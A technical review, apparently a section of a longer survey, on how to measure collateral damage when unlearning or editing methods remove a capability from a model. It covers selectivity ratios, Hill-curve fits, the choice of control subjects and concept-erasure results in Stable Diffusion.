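As a control on the first model, Zhou and colleagues also trained randomly chosen sets of 96 attention matrices to a similar level of removal. The model then answered 182 to 186 GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 190 for MAST. The difference is small, and the test is not very demanding, because any set of 96 matrices out of 112 shares at least 80 with the set MAST selected.

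#### A sweep with a jump and a reversal

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report a sweep of eight learning rates for each of three methods, which they used to choose unlearned models as teachers for new models. In one experiment, the target was multiplication and division, and the neighbor was addition and subtraction. These are the results for gradient difference, with ten training steps per run.

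| Learning rate | Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| $6\times10^{-6}$ | 83.8% | 91.3% |
| $7\times10^{-6}$ | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| $8\times10^{-6}$ | 1.5% | 81.5% |
| $9\times10^{-6}$ | 0% | 74.0% |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0% | 74.8% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0% | 18.3% |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 28.0% | 80.3% |
| $4\times10^{-5}$ | 17.8% | 79.0% |

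The model lost 4% of the target capability at a learning rate of $7\times10^{-6}$ and 98% at $8\times10^{-6}$. With a floor of zero, it first lost half of the neighboring capability between $1\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, so the selectivity ratio is between 1.25 and 2.9. But at $3\times10^{-5}$, the neighboring capability was almost back to its original level and the target had partly returned. With only one result listed per setting, this recovery could be chance variation in a single run, or the retain loss could have repaired the damage.

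The other two methods removed more than half of the target even at the lowest learning rate tested, so we have only lower bounds on their ratios. MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words on target text, removed 85% of the target at $6\times10^{-5}$. The neighbor reached half-loss between $2\times10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$, so the ratio is above 3.3. RMU removed 74% of the target at its lowest setting, and its ratio is above 1.7. These lower bounds don't let us rank the three methods, since the true ratios for MaxEnt and RMU could be much higher.

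Matched removal ranks them more clearly. The table uses the setting for each method that removed 97–98% of the target.

| Method | Learning rate | Target lost | Neighbor lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | $8\times10^{-6}$ | 98% | 7% |
| MaxEnt | $8\times10^{-5}$ | 98% | 8% |
| RMU | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 97% | 49% |

RMU was much less selective than gradient difference and MaxEnt in this experiment. The difference between those two is too small to mean much.

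### When does a Hill curve fit?

If data follow a Hill curve that starts at zero and can reach complete loss, the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the strength, and the slope of that line is the Hill slope. If the slope is very different at weak and strong settings, one Hill curve does not describe the data.

A second experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to passing. They used RMU to remove Korean from a model that knew Korean and English, and measured its loss on text in both languages. The calculation requires a floor, which for a loss is an upper limit. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 word pieces the model can produce gives a loss of about 12.5, and MaxEnt leveled off near that value on Korean. The slopes below use 12.5 as the floor for the two language curves and zero for the others.

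| Capability and intervention | Slope at weaker settings | Slope at stronger settings |
|---|---|---|
| Korean, RMU | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| English, RMU | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Math in the 1.5B model, pruning | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Code in the 1.5B model, pruning | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| MATH target, MAST | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| Multiplication and division, gradient difference | 1.0 | 54 |

For RMU, the half-loss strengths are about $1.4\times10^{-5}$ for Korean and $5.5\times10^{-5}$ for English, a selectivity ratio of 4. Because the slopes are shallow, the removal is not selective in practice. At the highest learning rate, the model had lost 86% of its Korean and 65% of its English by this measure. The ratio also depends on the floor, which is the loss of a model that has never seen the language. If the floor for Korean were 10 instead of 12.5, even the lowest learning rate would be past the half-loss strength for Korean.

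In the other four rows, the curve becomes much steeper at stronger settings, probably in part because the model breaks down generally. When the MAST learning rate rose from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $1.5\times10^{-5}$, the loss of GSM8K jumped from 3% to 69% and the loss of the other MATH topics from 8% to 84%, and the loss of the target jumped too. In the small math model that Siam and colleagues pruned, the share of outputs that repeated endlessly or didn't end properly rose from 6% at 20% pruning to 59% at 35%. If the model breaks down before it has lost half of the target, all the half-loss strengths fall close together and the ratio approaches 1. The ratio is then a poor measure of how selective the method was at settings a developer might use.

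A team can locate a half-loss strength even when the threshold is sharp. In the arithmetic experiment, two adjacent learning rates locate the target's half-loss strength to within 14%. But the shape of the curve between them is unknown, so the two measurements are more informative than a fitted slope.

A Hill curve can only rise or only fall, so it can't fit the whole range when the data reverse direction. If the reversal happens after the outputs become incoherent, as in Pinto's failed case, a team can reasonably fit the curve only to data from strengths below the collapse. If the model still works, as it seemed to at the highest learning rates in the arithmetic experiment, the reversal is a real feature of the method, and the team should show the whole curve.

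The Hill equation can fit a plateau, because one of its four parameters is the maximum effect. But the half-loss strength is hard to estimate when every tested strength is already on the plateau. With MaxEnt, for example, the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 in the original model to 11.3 at the lowest learning rate and 12.4 at the highest. Many curves could join the first two values, so the half-loss strength could be almost anywhere below the lowest learning rate.

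A Hill curve is a reasonable summary when the loss grows steadily over several strengths and the model stays coherent throughout. Checking this requires measurements at three or more strengths where the capability is partly lost, because a straight line passes through any two points.

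## Which neighboring capabilities should serve as controls?

A dose-response curve can show damage only to the capabilities researchers tested. A method may look very selective because they compared the target with a control that was never at risk. Researchers can make this mistake without noticing, since the most convenient controls are often general exams far from the target.

### Links, categories and wording

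A developer might want a model to forget Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian born in Florence. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, use this case to show how neighbors can differ. Florence is a direct neighbor because a fact about Varchi mentions it. Other Italian scholars from a similar period, such as Leonardo Bruni and Petrarch, are indirect neighbors because they share a category with Varchi. The question "When was Donald Trump born?" is a neighbor only in wording because it has the same form as a question about Varchi's birth.

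Wikipedia's hyperlinks make direct neighbors easy to collect, but some datasets only count two pages as neighbors if they link to each other. Varchi's page links to Florence, but Florence's page doesn't link back, so those datasets would leave Florence out. Even a complete set of links misses subjects that have no stated connection with the target but depend on the same weights.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained an image classifier to sort photographs of 100 kinds of object into 20 broad groups, such as fish. They then removed one of the five kinds of fish, aquarium fish, and tested the other four kinds of fish separately from the remaining 95 classes. These are the accuracies on new photographs for the original model and after each of three existing unlearning methods.

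| Method | Aquarium fish (target) | Other fish | Other 95 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| GDR | 8.7% | 22.3% | 79.9% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |

With DELETE, average accuracy over all 99 retained classes falls only from 85.1% to 78.9%, even though the model can hardly recognize any kind of fish. This case is unusually hard because all five kinds share the label "fish", so the model has to stop giving that label to aquarium fish but keep giving it to the other four.

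Controls chosen by category are only as reliable as the classification used to choose them. Bushipaka and colleagues asked a language model to suggest people in the same profession as each target, and they acknowledge that this limits how far their results generalize. Controls chosen this way also miss damage to questions that share the form of the forgotten ones but not their subject. Bushipaka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which questions with the same form suffered most. They wrote their own control questions in a similar form to the target questions, so they cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of subject.

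### RippleBench and distance in an embedding

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Comparing these lists can then show how close two subjects are, and no one has to decide in advance which categories matter.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a large set of controls this way. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to name the topic of each of the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP, which gave 584 topics. For each topic they retrieved the 1,000 English Wikipedia articles with the closest embeddings. Claude then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. The benchmark has 352,961 questions at 999 distances, where distance is an article's rank in the search results. They also plot results against the similarity score.

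When the topic is one influenza virus, the first ten articles cover other influenza viruses and the disease itself. Articles ranked 50 to 100 cover other virus families, and those ranked 250 to 500 cover general biomedical subjects such as herd immunity and DNA sequencing. Articles ranked beyond 500 are unrelated to the topic and include lists of films.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using altered models that another team had released. The original model's accuracy was high at every distance. With every method, accuracy was lowest close to the removed topics, and with nearly all of them it rose again with distance. The recovery differed a great deal between methods:

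- With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance.
- With RMU, accuracy also recovered with distance, but it fell steadily from one saved checkpoint to the next as training went on. ELM's accuracy dropped sharply at the early checkpoints and then partly came back.
- With gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to withstand later attempts to restore the knowledge, accuracy fell steeply and stayed well below the original even on remote subjects.

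Earlier evaluations of the same methods used MMLU and reported little loss. The ELM curve was nearly identical across four model families, and the RMU curve across the two on which it was tested.

Accuracy was also much lower on WMDP's own questions than on questions about the nearest Wikipedia topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings but leave most of the underlying knowledge in place. That may be right, but the neighboring questions may also be easier, since Claude wrote them from encyclopedia articles, while experts wrote the WMDP questions to test specialized knowledge. Crowd workers found no change in question quality with distance, but they compared RippleBench questions only with one another, not with WMDP's.

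The far end of the curves may also make damage appear to spread further than it does. An article can be far from one WMDP topic and close to another, and the benchmark then counts it at both distances. On average, each question appears at nearly eight distances. But the unlearning methods removed all the topics at once, so some questions labeled as distant are close to another part of the target. Rinberg and colleagues mention the alternative of counting each article only at its smallest distance, which seems better suited to a target with many parts.

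Another problem is that the correct answer is B or C in 82% of the questions. A damaged model that always chose C would score 44%, while one that always chose A would score 10%. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the original and altered models see the same questions, so the imbalance should cancel out. But it may not if the damage changes which letter a model tends to choose when it guesses. Shuffling the options would remove the problem.

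Embedding distance also mixes different senses of a word. The neighbors of Agent Orange, the herbicide, include an album, a fruit and a color. The same rank can also mean different degrees of closeness. The article at rank 400 may still be closely related to influenza, a subject with many articles, while the one at rank 50 for a small subject is already less related. When crowd workers judged which of two articles was closer to a topic, they agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time if one article was very close and the other distant. If both were distant, their agreement was no better than chance. Broad bands of distance are therefore more reliable than exact ranks.

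### Neighbors in the model's own representations

RippleBench's embedding comes from a separate model, which may group subjects differently from the model under test. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) used the tested model's own activations instead. They removed 5,000 random photographs from an image classifier's training data. For each one, they found the most similar retained photograph of the same class, which gave 4,575 different neighbors.

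These neighbors were poor detectors of damage. In the results table, accuracy on them after unlearning with the baseline method was 0.31 percentage points below that of a retrained model, compared with 0.49 points for the retained photographs as a whole. On photographs from outside the training data, the gap was 2.58 points. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the neighbors are typical examples, which a model easily relearns from similar ones. The gap on the neighbors may also be small simply because the method finished by training on the retained photographs, which included the neighbors.

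Requiring a neighbor to belong to the same class excludes close examples from other classes. A photograph of a bird may lie close to photographs of cats in the model's activations, but this procedure would never select the cats.

### Searching for whatever broke

These approaches all predict where damage will appear. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead looked for failures directly. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question whose answer isn't in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the altered model answers badly.

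They took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. A passage about mixing dangerous substances might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. They then used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions, rewarding it for variety and for questions the altered model answered poorly. A third model graded the answers from 1 to 10. These are their results for RMU on Zephyr-7B.

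| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (open questions, out of 10) | 7.26 | 6.96 |
| Keyword questions (out of 10) | 7.85 | 4.50 |
| Questions found by search (out of 10) | 7.75 | 1.04 |

The altered model got the lowest grade on 45.7% of the keyword questions and 98.7% of the searched ones, usually because its answer was incomplete or meaningless. For example, it could not coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

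Ko and colleagues kept only searched questions that had already produced the worst possible result, so the 98.7% figure had to be high. It shows that holes exist, but it doesn't estimate how often the model fails. The keyword figure is closer to a failure rate because the keyword questions did not depend on the altered model's answers. It comes from 105 questions, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

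The choice of subject seems to matter more than the format. Format could explain part of the contrast with MMLU, since writing an answer is harder than choosing one, but MT-Bench also requires written answers and its score barely fell.

Adding the discovered questions to the retain set did not stop the model from failing others. Ko and colleagues tried this with a different method, LLMU, which combines gradient ascent on harmful text with training on retained text. They repeated the removal three times, each time including 600 of the questions found by the previous search. Each new search still found questions that the model failed, with 87–95% of the answers getting the lowest grade. When they instead waited until after the removal to train the model on the questions it was known to fail, its answers improved but some of the harmful content returned.

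Of these approaches, only a search can find damage nobody expected. Its results are hard to compare between methods, though, because each altered model gets its own questions and a longer search will probably find more failures. A fixed panel is better for comparisons, followed by a search for damage the panel missed.

### How a change in the prompt exposed hidden damage

Well-chosen control subjects can still give a misleading result if the prompts don't test the model hard enough. An early example comes from fact editing. CounterFact, the benchmark for ROME, checks similar subjects after each edit. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) changed only the prompts about those subjects. Its version, CounterFact+, puts a statement of the edited fact before each of these prompts. For example, after an edit that makes the actress Danielle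 Darrieux a native English speaker, the model reads that her mother tongue is English and then has to complete a sentence about Montesquieu's native language.

The table gives neighborhood scores for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The score is the share of prompts for which the correct answer stays more probable than the edited one.

| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
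| None (original) | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

With the old prompts, all three methods seemed to do little damage, and MEMIT looked best. With the new ones, constrained fine-tuning looked best and ROME worst.

The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, because the added sentence mentions the wrong answer and makes it more likely. The edited models should therefore be compared with 0.63. Relative to that score, constrained fine-tuning lost 14%, MEMIT 37% and ROME 48%. Constrained fine-tuning was also less reliable when the edited fact was reworded, so part of its advantage may come from a weaker edit.

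Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a second measure, neighborhood KL divergence, because the neighborhood score uses only two possible answers. An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome can also make the model more likely to mention the Vatican, which the score would not detect. The new measure is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' next-word predictions, averaged over the neighbor prompts. With the new prompts, the divergence rose about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT in GPT-J, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning.

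These 2023 experiments tested single edits to models that are now old, but the design is still useful. Asking each control question twice, once alone and once after a sentence about the target, tests whether the damage appears only when the target is mentioned. The original model has to answer both versions as well.

### Every skill as target and control

A team that tests only one target can't tell whether its results are typical. A grid avoids this problem by making each capability the target once and a control the rest of the time. With ten capabilities, the team makes ten altered models and tests each model on all ten capabilities, which gives 100 results.

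Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, did this for ten skills of a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The policy they altered is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For each skill, they subtracted the starting weights from the weights of a copy of the network trained on that skill alone. They then multiplied this difference by a strength and subtracted the result from the weights of the policy that could do all ten. Each cell of the grid is the success rate over 20 attempts.

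At a strength of 1, the edit suppressed five skills while leaving the controls with a reasonable average. Three other skills still had success rates of 30–100%. For the remaining two, the edit removed the target skill and nearly everything else. Had Wang and colleagues tested only one skill, they could have reached any of three conflicting conclusions.

For the five suppressible skills, they chose the best strength using one set of starting positions and measured the results on another. Each retention figure below is an average over nine controls, relative to the unedited policy. The last column shows the success rate of the control that did worst.

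| Target skill | Strength | Target success | Average control retention | Worst control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0 | 0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Skill 2 | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Skill 3 | 1.0 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Skill 5 | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Skill 6 | 1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

All five edits would score as perfect on a test of the targets alone. The averages show that one of them ruined the policy, but only the last column shows that three edits with averages of 48–65% also wiped out at least one unrelated skill.

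Comparing methods by their worst control instead of their average can also change the result. For skill 0, the controls' average success rate was 88% after gradient difference and 74% after subtraction, but the worst control succeeded in 35% of attempts with both methods. The higher average would not help a user who depends on that skill.

However, the worst result in a panel partly reflects bad luck. Suppose nine controls all have a true success rate of 75% and each gets 20 attempts. The lowest observed rate will be about 60% on average, even though no control is worse than the others. The lowest rate also tends to fall as a team adds controls, which would penalize a thorough panel. A team can correct for this by finding the worst control in one set of trials and measuring it again in a new set.

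Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the counts for the target and every control, along with the average and worst retention. They also advise leaving targets that resisted removal out of any average of control scores. An edit that fails to remove its target often leaves the controls intact too, so including these cases makes the method look more selective than it is. On a second group of robot tasks, the controls averaged 62%, largely because the edit had failed on several targets.

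A grid takes more work than a single row. The robot grid needed 2,000 attempts, and a gradient method would need at least one training run for each target. Four or five capabilities may be enough to see whether one target is unusual. A small grid can also show when removing one skill harms a second but removing the second doesn't harm the first, which no symmetric measure of distance could predict.

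### Matching controls to the target

Controls should start at about the same accuracy as the target and use the same kind of question. If a capability starts near its floor, its accuracy can't fall measurably. When Wang and colleagues repeated their test on another robot model, they had to set one target aside because the unedited policy succeeded in only 10% of attempts. Damage can also go undetected when accuracy starts near 100%, because the model may lose much of its margin on every question before it gets any wrong.

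Matching capabilities by keeping only the questions that the original model answers correctly makes harmless changes look damaging. Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of the questions on a four-option exam correctly and picks at random on the rest, which gives a score of 70%. One in seven of its correct answers is then due to chance. If a harmless change to the model leads to new random picks, its score on the selected questions drops from 100% to about 89%. A team can avoid this by selecting questions with the options in one order and measuring the starting score with the options in a different order.

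### Keeping controls out of the retain set

Training directly protects the capabilities in the retain set, so their scores are weak evidence about capabilities without that protection. In the LLMU results from Ko and colleagues, the retain set was TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. After unlearning, the TruthfulQA score rose from 56.0% to 60.7% while the ARC-easy score fell from 79.9% to 69.2%, so a team that used TruthfulQA as its only control would have reported an improvement.

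New questions about subjects in the retain set test only whether the protection extends to the rest of those subjects. For example, when Bushipaka and colleagues removed a fact linking the bookseller Adrienne Monnier to Paris, they wrote new test questions about Paris, but their retain set also contained facts about Paris and other direct neighbors. To measure the effect on an unprotected subject, a team has to leave the whole subject out of the retain set.

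The method that Cheng and colleagues propose has the same issue, because its second stage trains specifically on the other four kinds of fish. It kept accuracy on those four at 78.2% while reducing accuracy on aquarium fish to 2.3%, far better than the methods in the table above. This is good evidence that known neighbors can be protected, but it isn't evidence about neighbors that the developer failed to list.

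*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) argues that the retain set in effect defines what a model forgets. It calls for controls that resemble the target in meaning, sentence structure and vocabulary. Bushipaka and colleagues provide some support for the first point. Under all three methods they tested, a retain set of indirect neighbors preserved more of the separate test material than one of direct neighbors did. The indirect set was also about three times as large, so its size may explain the difference.

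Controls can also leak if a team uses them to choose the method's settings. *Storage Is Not Strategy* avoids this by using separate sets of text to decide which weights to train, including one for behavior that the retain set doesn't cover. It keeps the final test results out of that decision. A team that tunes on some controls should likewise report its main results on others.

### When a neighbor needs the target knowledge

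Some damage to near neighbors is unavoidable. A general virology exam may include questions that require some of the hazardous knowledge, so even a perfect removal would lower the score. Counting the whole drop as collateral damage would penalize a method for removing the knowledge it was meant to remove.

Ko and colleagues removed overlap by having a language model discard any question that a text in the forget set could help answer. For the biology task, this filter and a check for badly formed questions reduced 1,000 keyword questions to 105. The forget set consisted of research papers with much harmless content, so the filter probably also discarded many legitimate controls. It also removed the questions closest to the target, where damage is usually worst.

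Another option is to keep the overlapping questions and adjust the expected score. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option neighbor exam, and experts judge that a fifth of the questions need target knowledge. If the model guessed on those and kept its accuracy on the others, it would score

$$0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.69 .$$

A fall from 80% to 69% is then an expected result of the removal, and only a further fall is collateral damage. The experts should sort the questions before anyone sees the results, because otherwise they could easily classify every failure as overlap.

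Where retraining is feasible, a retrained model gives a more objective measure of how much damage to the controls is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues trained a robot policy without skill 0, and its control skills succeeded in 96% of attempts on average, slightly more than in the unedited policy. Almost all of the damage from subtracting that skill was therefore avoidable. By contrast, when Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues applied their best unlearning method to a classifier, its accuracy on cats fell from 78.3% to 68.9%, but a model retrained without the removed photographs scored even lower, at 67.4%. Missing data explains some of the retrained model's drop, but that model also had fewer passes through the data.

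If most questions that test a neighboring capability require target knowledge, the developer has probably drawn the boundary in the wrong place. The developer can then either include that capability in the target or remove less.

### An example panel for virology

The hypothetical panel below is for an intervention that removes 90% of a model's hazardous virology knowledge. Each subject has 400 four-option questions, so the floor from guessing is 25%. The retain set covers none of these subjects.

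| Tier | Subject | Before | After | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | General virology | 70% | 46% | 0.53 |
| Near | Immunology | 72% | 61% | 0.23 |
| Near | Bacteriology | 68% | 60% | 0.19 |
| Middle | Epidemiology | 70% | 64% | 0.13 |
| Middle | Genetics | 71% | 67% | 0.09 |
| Middle | Clinical medicine | 69% | 67% | 0.05 |
| Distant | Physics | 67% | 66% | 0.02 |
| Distant | World history | 73% | 73% | 0.00 |
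| Distant | Law | 66% | 66% | 0.00 |
| Wording only | Computer viruses | 68% | 62% | 0.14 |

The average loss is 0.32 in the near tier, 0.09 in the middle tier and 0.01 in the distant tier. The average over all nine subjects in those tiers is 0.14, which obscures the loss of more than half of the model's general virology. Adding more distant subjects would lower the overall average further without changing the model, so the tiers need separate averages. With 400 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the small changes in clinical medicine and physics could be due to chance.

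Suppose reviewers had marked a fifth of the general virology questions as needing target knowledge. The model scored 70% on both groups before the removal, and afterward it scores 30% on the marked questions and 50% on the rest. The fraction lost on the rest is 0.44, so overlap with the target knowledge accounts for only a small part of the damage.

The model's performance fell about as much on computer viruses as on epidemiology, even though computer viruses share little with the target except a word. Before concluding that the shared word caused the loss, the team should test another computing subject, such as networking, in case the intervention damaged the model's computing ability in general. The team could also repeat the panel with a sentence about viruses before every question, and then search for failures in subjects that the panel left out.

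The team could turn the panel into a grid by removing some of the harmless subjects one at a time and testing the others after each removal. If general virology also lost half its score when immunology or genetics was removed, it would be a fragile capability in this model, and its loss in the table would be weaker evidence of a special connection with the hazardous material.

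## Is collateral damage the fault of the method or of the target?

Suppose a team removes a model's knowledge of hazardous virology, and the model also loses half of its knowledge of general virology. The method may be crude, or the two subjects may share so much inside the model that any method would damage both. The selectivity ratio is low in either case. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can try several methods on one target, try one method on several targets, and measure beforehand how much each target shares with related subjects.

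In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) removed the ability to draw objects such as dogs and castles from Stable Diffusion, an image model that works from written prompts. They argue that overlap between a target and its neighbors limits how selective any method can be. Their results suggest that overlap matters, but the choice of method made a bigger difference.

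### Measuring the overlap before removal

Stable Diffusion refines random noise into a picture over 50 steps. In certain layers, it combines the unfinished picture with the words of the prompt. Wang and colleagues recorded the activations in one of these layers at step 25, using 50 prompts for each concept. The prompts for two concepts differed only in the concept's name, as in "a horse in a field" and "a donkey in a field". Each concept therefore has a cloud of 50 points in activation space.

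The entanglement coefficient, $\kappa$, is the share of the target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c\right)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)} ,$$

where $R_u$ is the target's region and $R_c$ is another concept's region, each widened by a small margin. A coefficient of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that other concepts cover the whole region.

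Nobody can compute these volumes directly in such a high-dimensional space, so Wang and colleagues counted points instead. For each target, they chose ten plausible neighbors and three unrelated controls, and computed the average activation for each concept. A candidate counted as a neighbor if the distance between its average and the target's was in the lowest quarter of all distances between concepts in that group. They then counted the target's points that had a neighbor's point within the median distance between two of the target's own points.

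The estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. The number of neighbors matters less than how much they cover. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse points, adding ponies raises this to 81%, and five more neighbors add nothing. Castle has six neighbors, such as fortress and palace, but each covers only 5–12% of its points.

The coefficient also depends on the step and layer at which it is measured. Castle's was 0.77 at step 10, and it ranged from 0 to 0.39 across six layers at step 25. The ranking of the targets was more stable, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on it. In one check, they report that castle's coefficient stays at 0.27 when a stricter cutoff leaves it with one neighbor, but this can't be right as reported because no single neighbor covers more than 12%.

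### A lower limit on the disturbance

The argument for a limit starts with a prompt that always produced the target. After a successful removal, it produces the target with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, so the probability has dropped by at least $1-\varepsilon$. If moving the activations by one unit can change this probability by at most $L$, the activations must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Prompts for other concepts that share the same region move just as far. If they make up a share $\kappa$ of all the other prompts, the average movement $\gamma$ over those prompts satisfies

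$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L} .$$

Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at 0.174. For a removal with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target's activations must move by about 5.5 units. Other concepts' activations must then move by an average of at least 4.9 units when the target is dog and at least 1.5 units when it is castle.

Each step of the argument needs an assumption, and some are much safer than others.

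Wang and colleagues tested whether the probability changes smoothly by comparing hundreds of pairs of prompts, replacing words with synonyms, changing the scene or naming a different concept. The probability never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of movement. This is reasonable support for smoothness, but the proof compares the original model with the altered one, and the test used only the original.

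Removing a target moves its activations by at least some minimum amount. Six methods for removing "horse" moved its activations by about 6 to 16 units on average, consistent with the predicted minimum of 5.5. TRUST, one of the six, moved the target by 15.8 units, neighbors by 8.8 and unrelated controls by 3.1.

The proof has to assume that activations near the target's move about as far as the target's own, because the regions include a margin. But a method can check the prompt first and act only when it mentions a castle. The activations for prompts about palaces could then stay where they were, even if they were close to those for castles.

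The weakest assumption is that a share $\kappa$ of the other prompts falls in the overlap. The coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, but the proof requires a share of the other prompts. Suppose the target's region has a volume of 1, the other concepts together fill a volume of 10, and the overlap is 0.8. The coefficient is then 0.8, but if prompts are spread evenly, only 8% of the other prompts are in the overlap, and the limit is ten times lower. The assumption is more believable if the average covers only close neighbors.

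Even if all four assumptions hold, the limit applies only to how far activations move inside the model. The activations for a donkey prompt could move a long way and the model could still produce a good picture of a donkey. The inequality therefore doesn't prove that a neighbor must lose performance, and any loss has to be measured separately.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether neighbors move in proportion to the coefficient. With STEREO, an aggressive method that also searches for and suppresses prompts that still bring the target back, the ratio of the neighbors' movement to the coefficient was nearly the same for all five targets. But they measured the coefficients in one layer and the movement in another. With the coefficients they list for the movement's layer, the ratio varies more than threefold. Their data support a general tendency better than an exact proportion.

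### What thirteen methods did to the neighbors

To measure the damage, Wang and colleagues had an image classifier label each picture with one of 65 concepts. The share erased is the proportion of pictures generated from prompts naming the target that no longer show it. Neighbor preservation is the classifier's accuracy on pictures of each neighbor after removal divided by its accuracy before, averaged over the neighbors. Control preservation is the same measure for unrelated concepts, such as cactus and jellyfish. The damage gap is control preservation minus neighbor preservation.

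These are averages over the five targets, in percent, except that SAeUron's leave out castle.

| Method | Target erased | Neighbors kept | Controls kept | Damage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 | 10.7 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 | 13.6 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 | 16.4 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 21.6 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 | 22.4 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 | 27.7 |
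| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 | 27.9 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 | 21.0 |
| SAeUron | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 | 30.2 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 | 30.3 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 | 31.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 37.4 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 | 52.8 |

No method both erased more than 90% of the target and kept more than 80% of the neighbors on average. Every method damaged neighbors more than controls.

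The damage gap can be small even when the damage is severe. When Wang and colleagues removed "horse" with STEREO, the model kept 15% of the neighbors and 27% of the controls, a gap of only 12 points. With SEOT, it kept 97% of the neighbors and 99% of the controls, a gap of 2 points. The gap measures how concentrated the damage is, so it needs to be reported alongside neighbor preservation.

The method matters, since CPE and STEREO both erased nearly everything they targeted, but CPE kept four times as much of the neighbors. To see how much the target matters too, we can compare two methods designed to resist indirect prompts.

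| Target | Coefficient | AdvUnlearn: erased | AdvUnlearn: neighbors kept | STEREO: erased | STEREO: neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 32% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 100% | 72% | 93% | 28% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 98% | 71% | 100% | 15% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 99% | 67% | 100% | 14% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 96% | 63% | 100% | 2% |

Under both methods, neighbor preservation falls as the coefficient rises. It is 20 points lower for dog than for castle with AdvUnlearn, and 30 points lower with STEREO. Switching from AdvUnlearn to STEREO on the same target lowers it by 45 to 61 points.

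Part of that difference might be because STEREO removed some targets more thoroughly. It did better on indirect prompts for horse and dog, such as prompts that mention a jockey and a racetrack without naming a horse. But for cat, AdvUnlearn did better on both direct and indirect prompts and still kept 72% of the neighbors, compared with 28% for STEREO, so STEREO's extra damage there was due to the method.

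The first five targets were a small sample, and four of them were animals with similar coefficients, so Wang and colleagues also tested four methods on snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, whose coefficients range from 0.37 to 0.83. Average neighbor preservation fell only from 65% to 59% over that range. For STEREO, which removed nearly all of every target, the rank correlation between the coefficient and neighbor preservation across all ten targets is about −0.8. This is fairly good evidence that overlap predicts which targets will be difficult, at least for this method.

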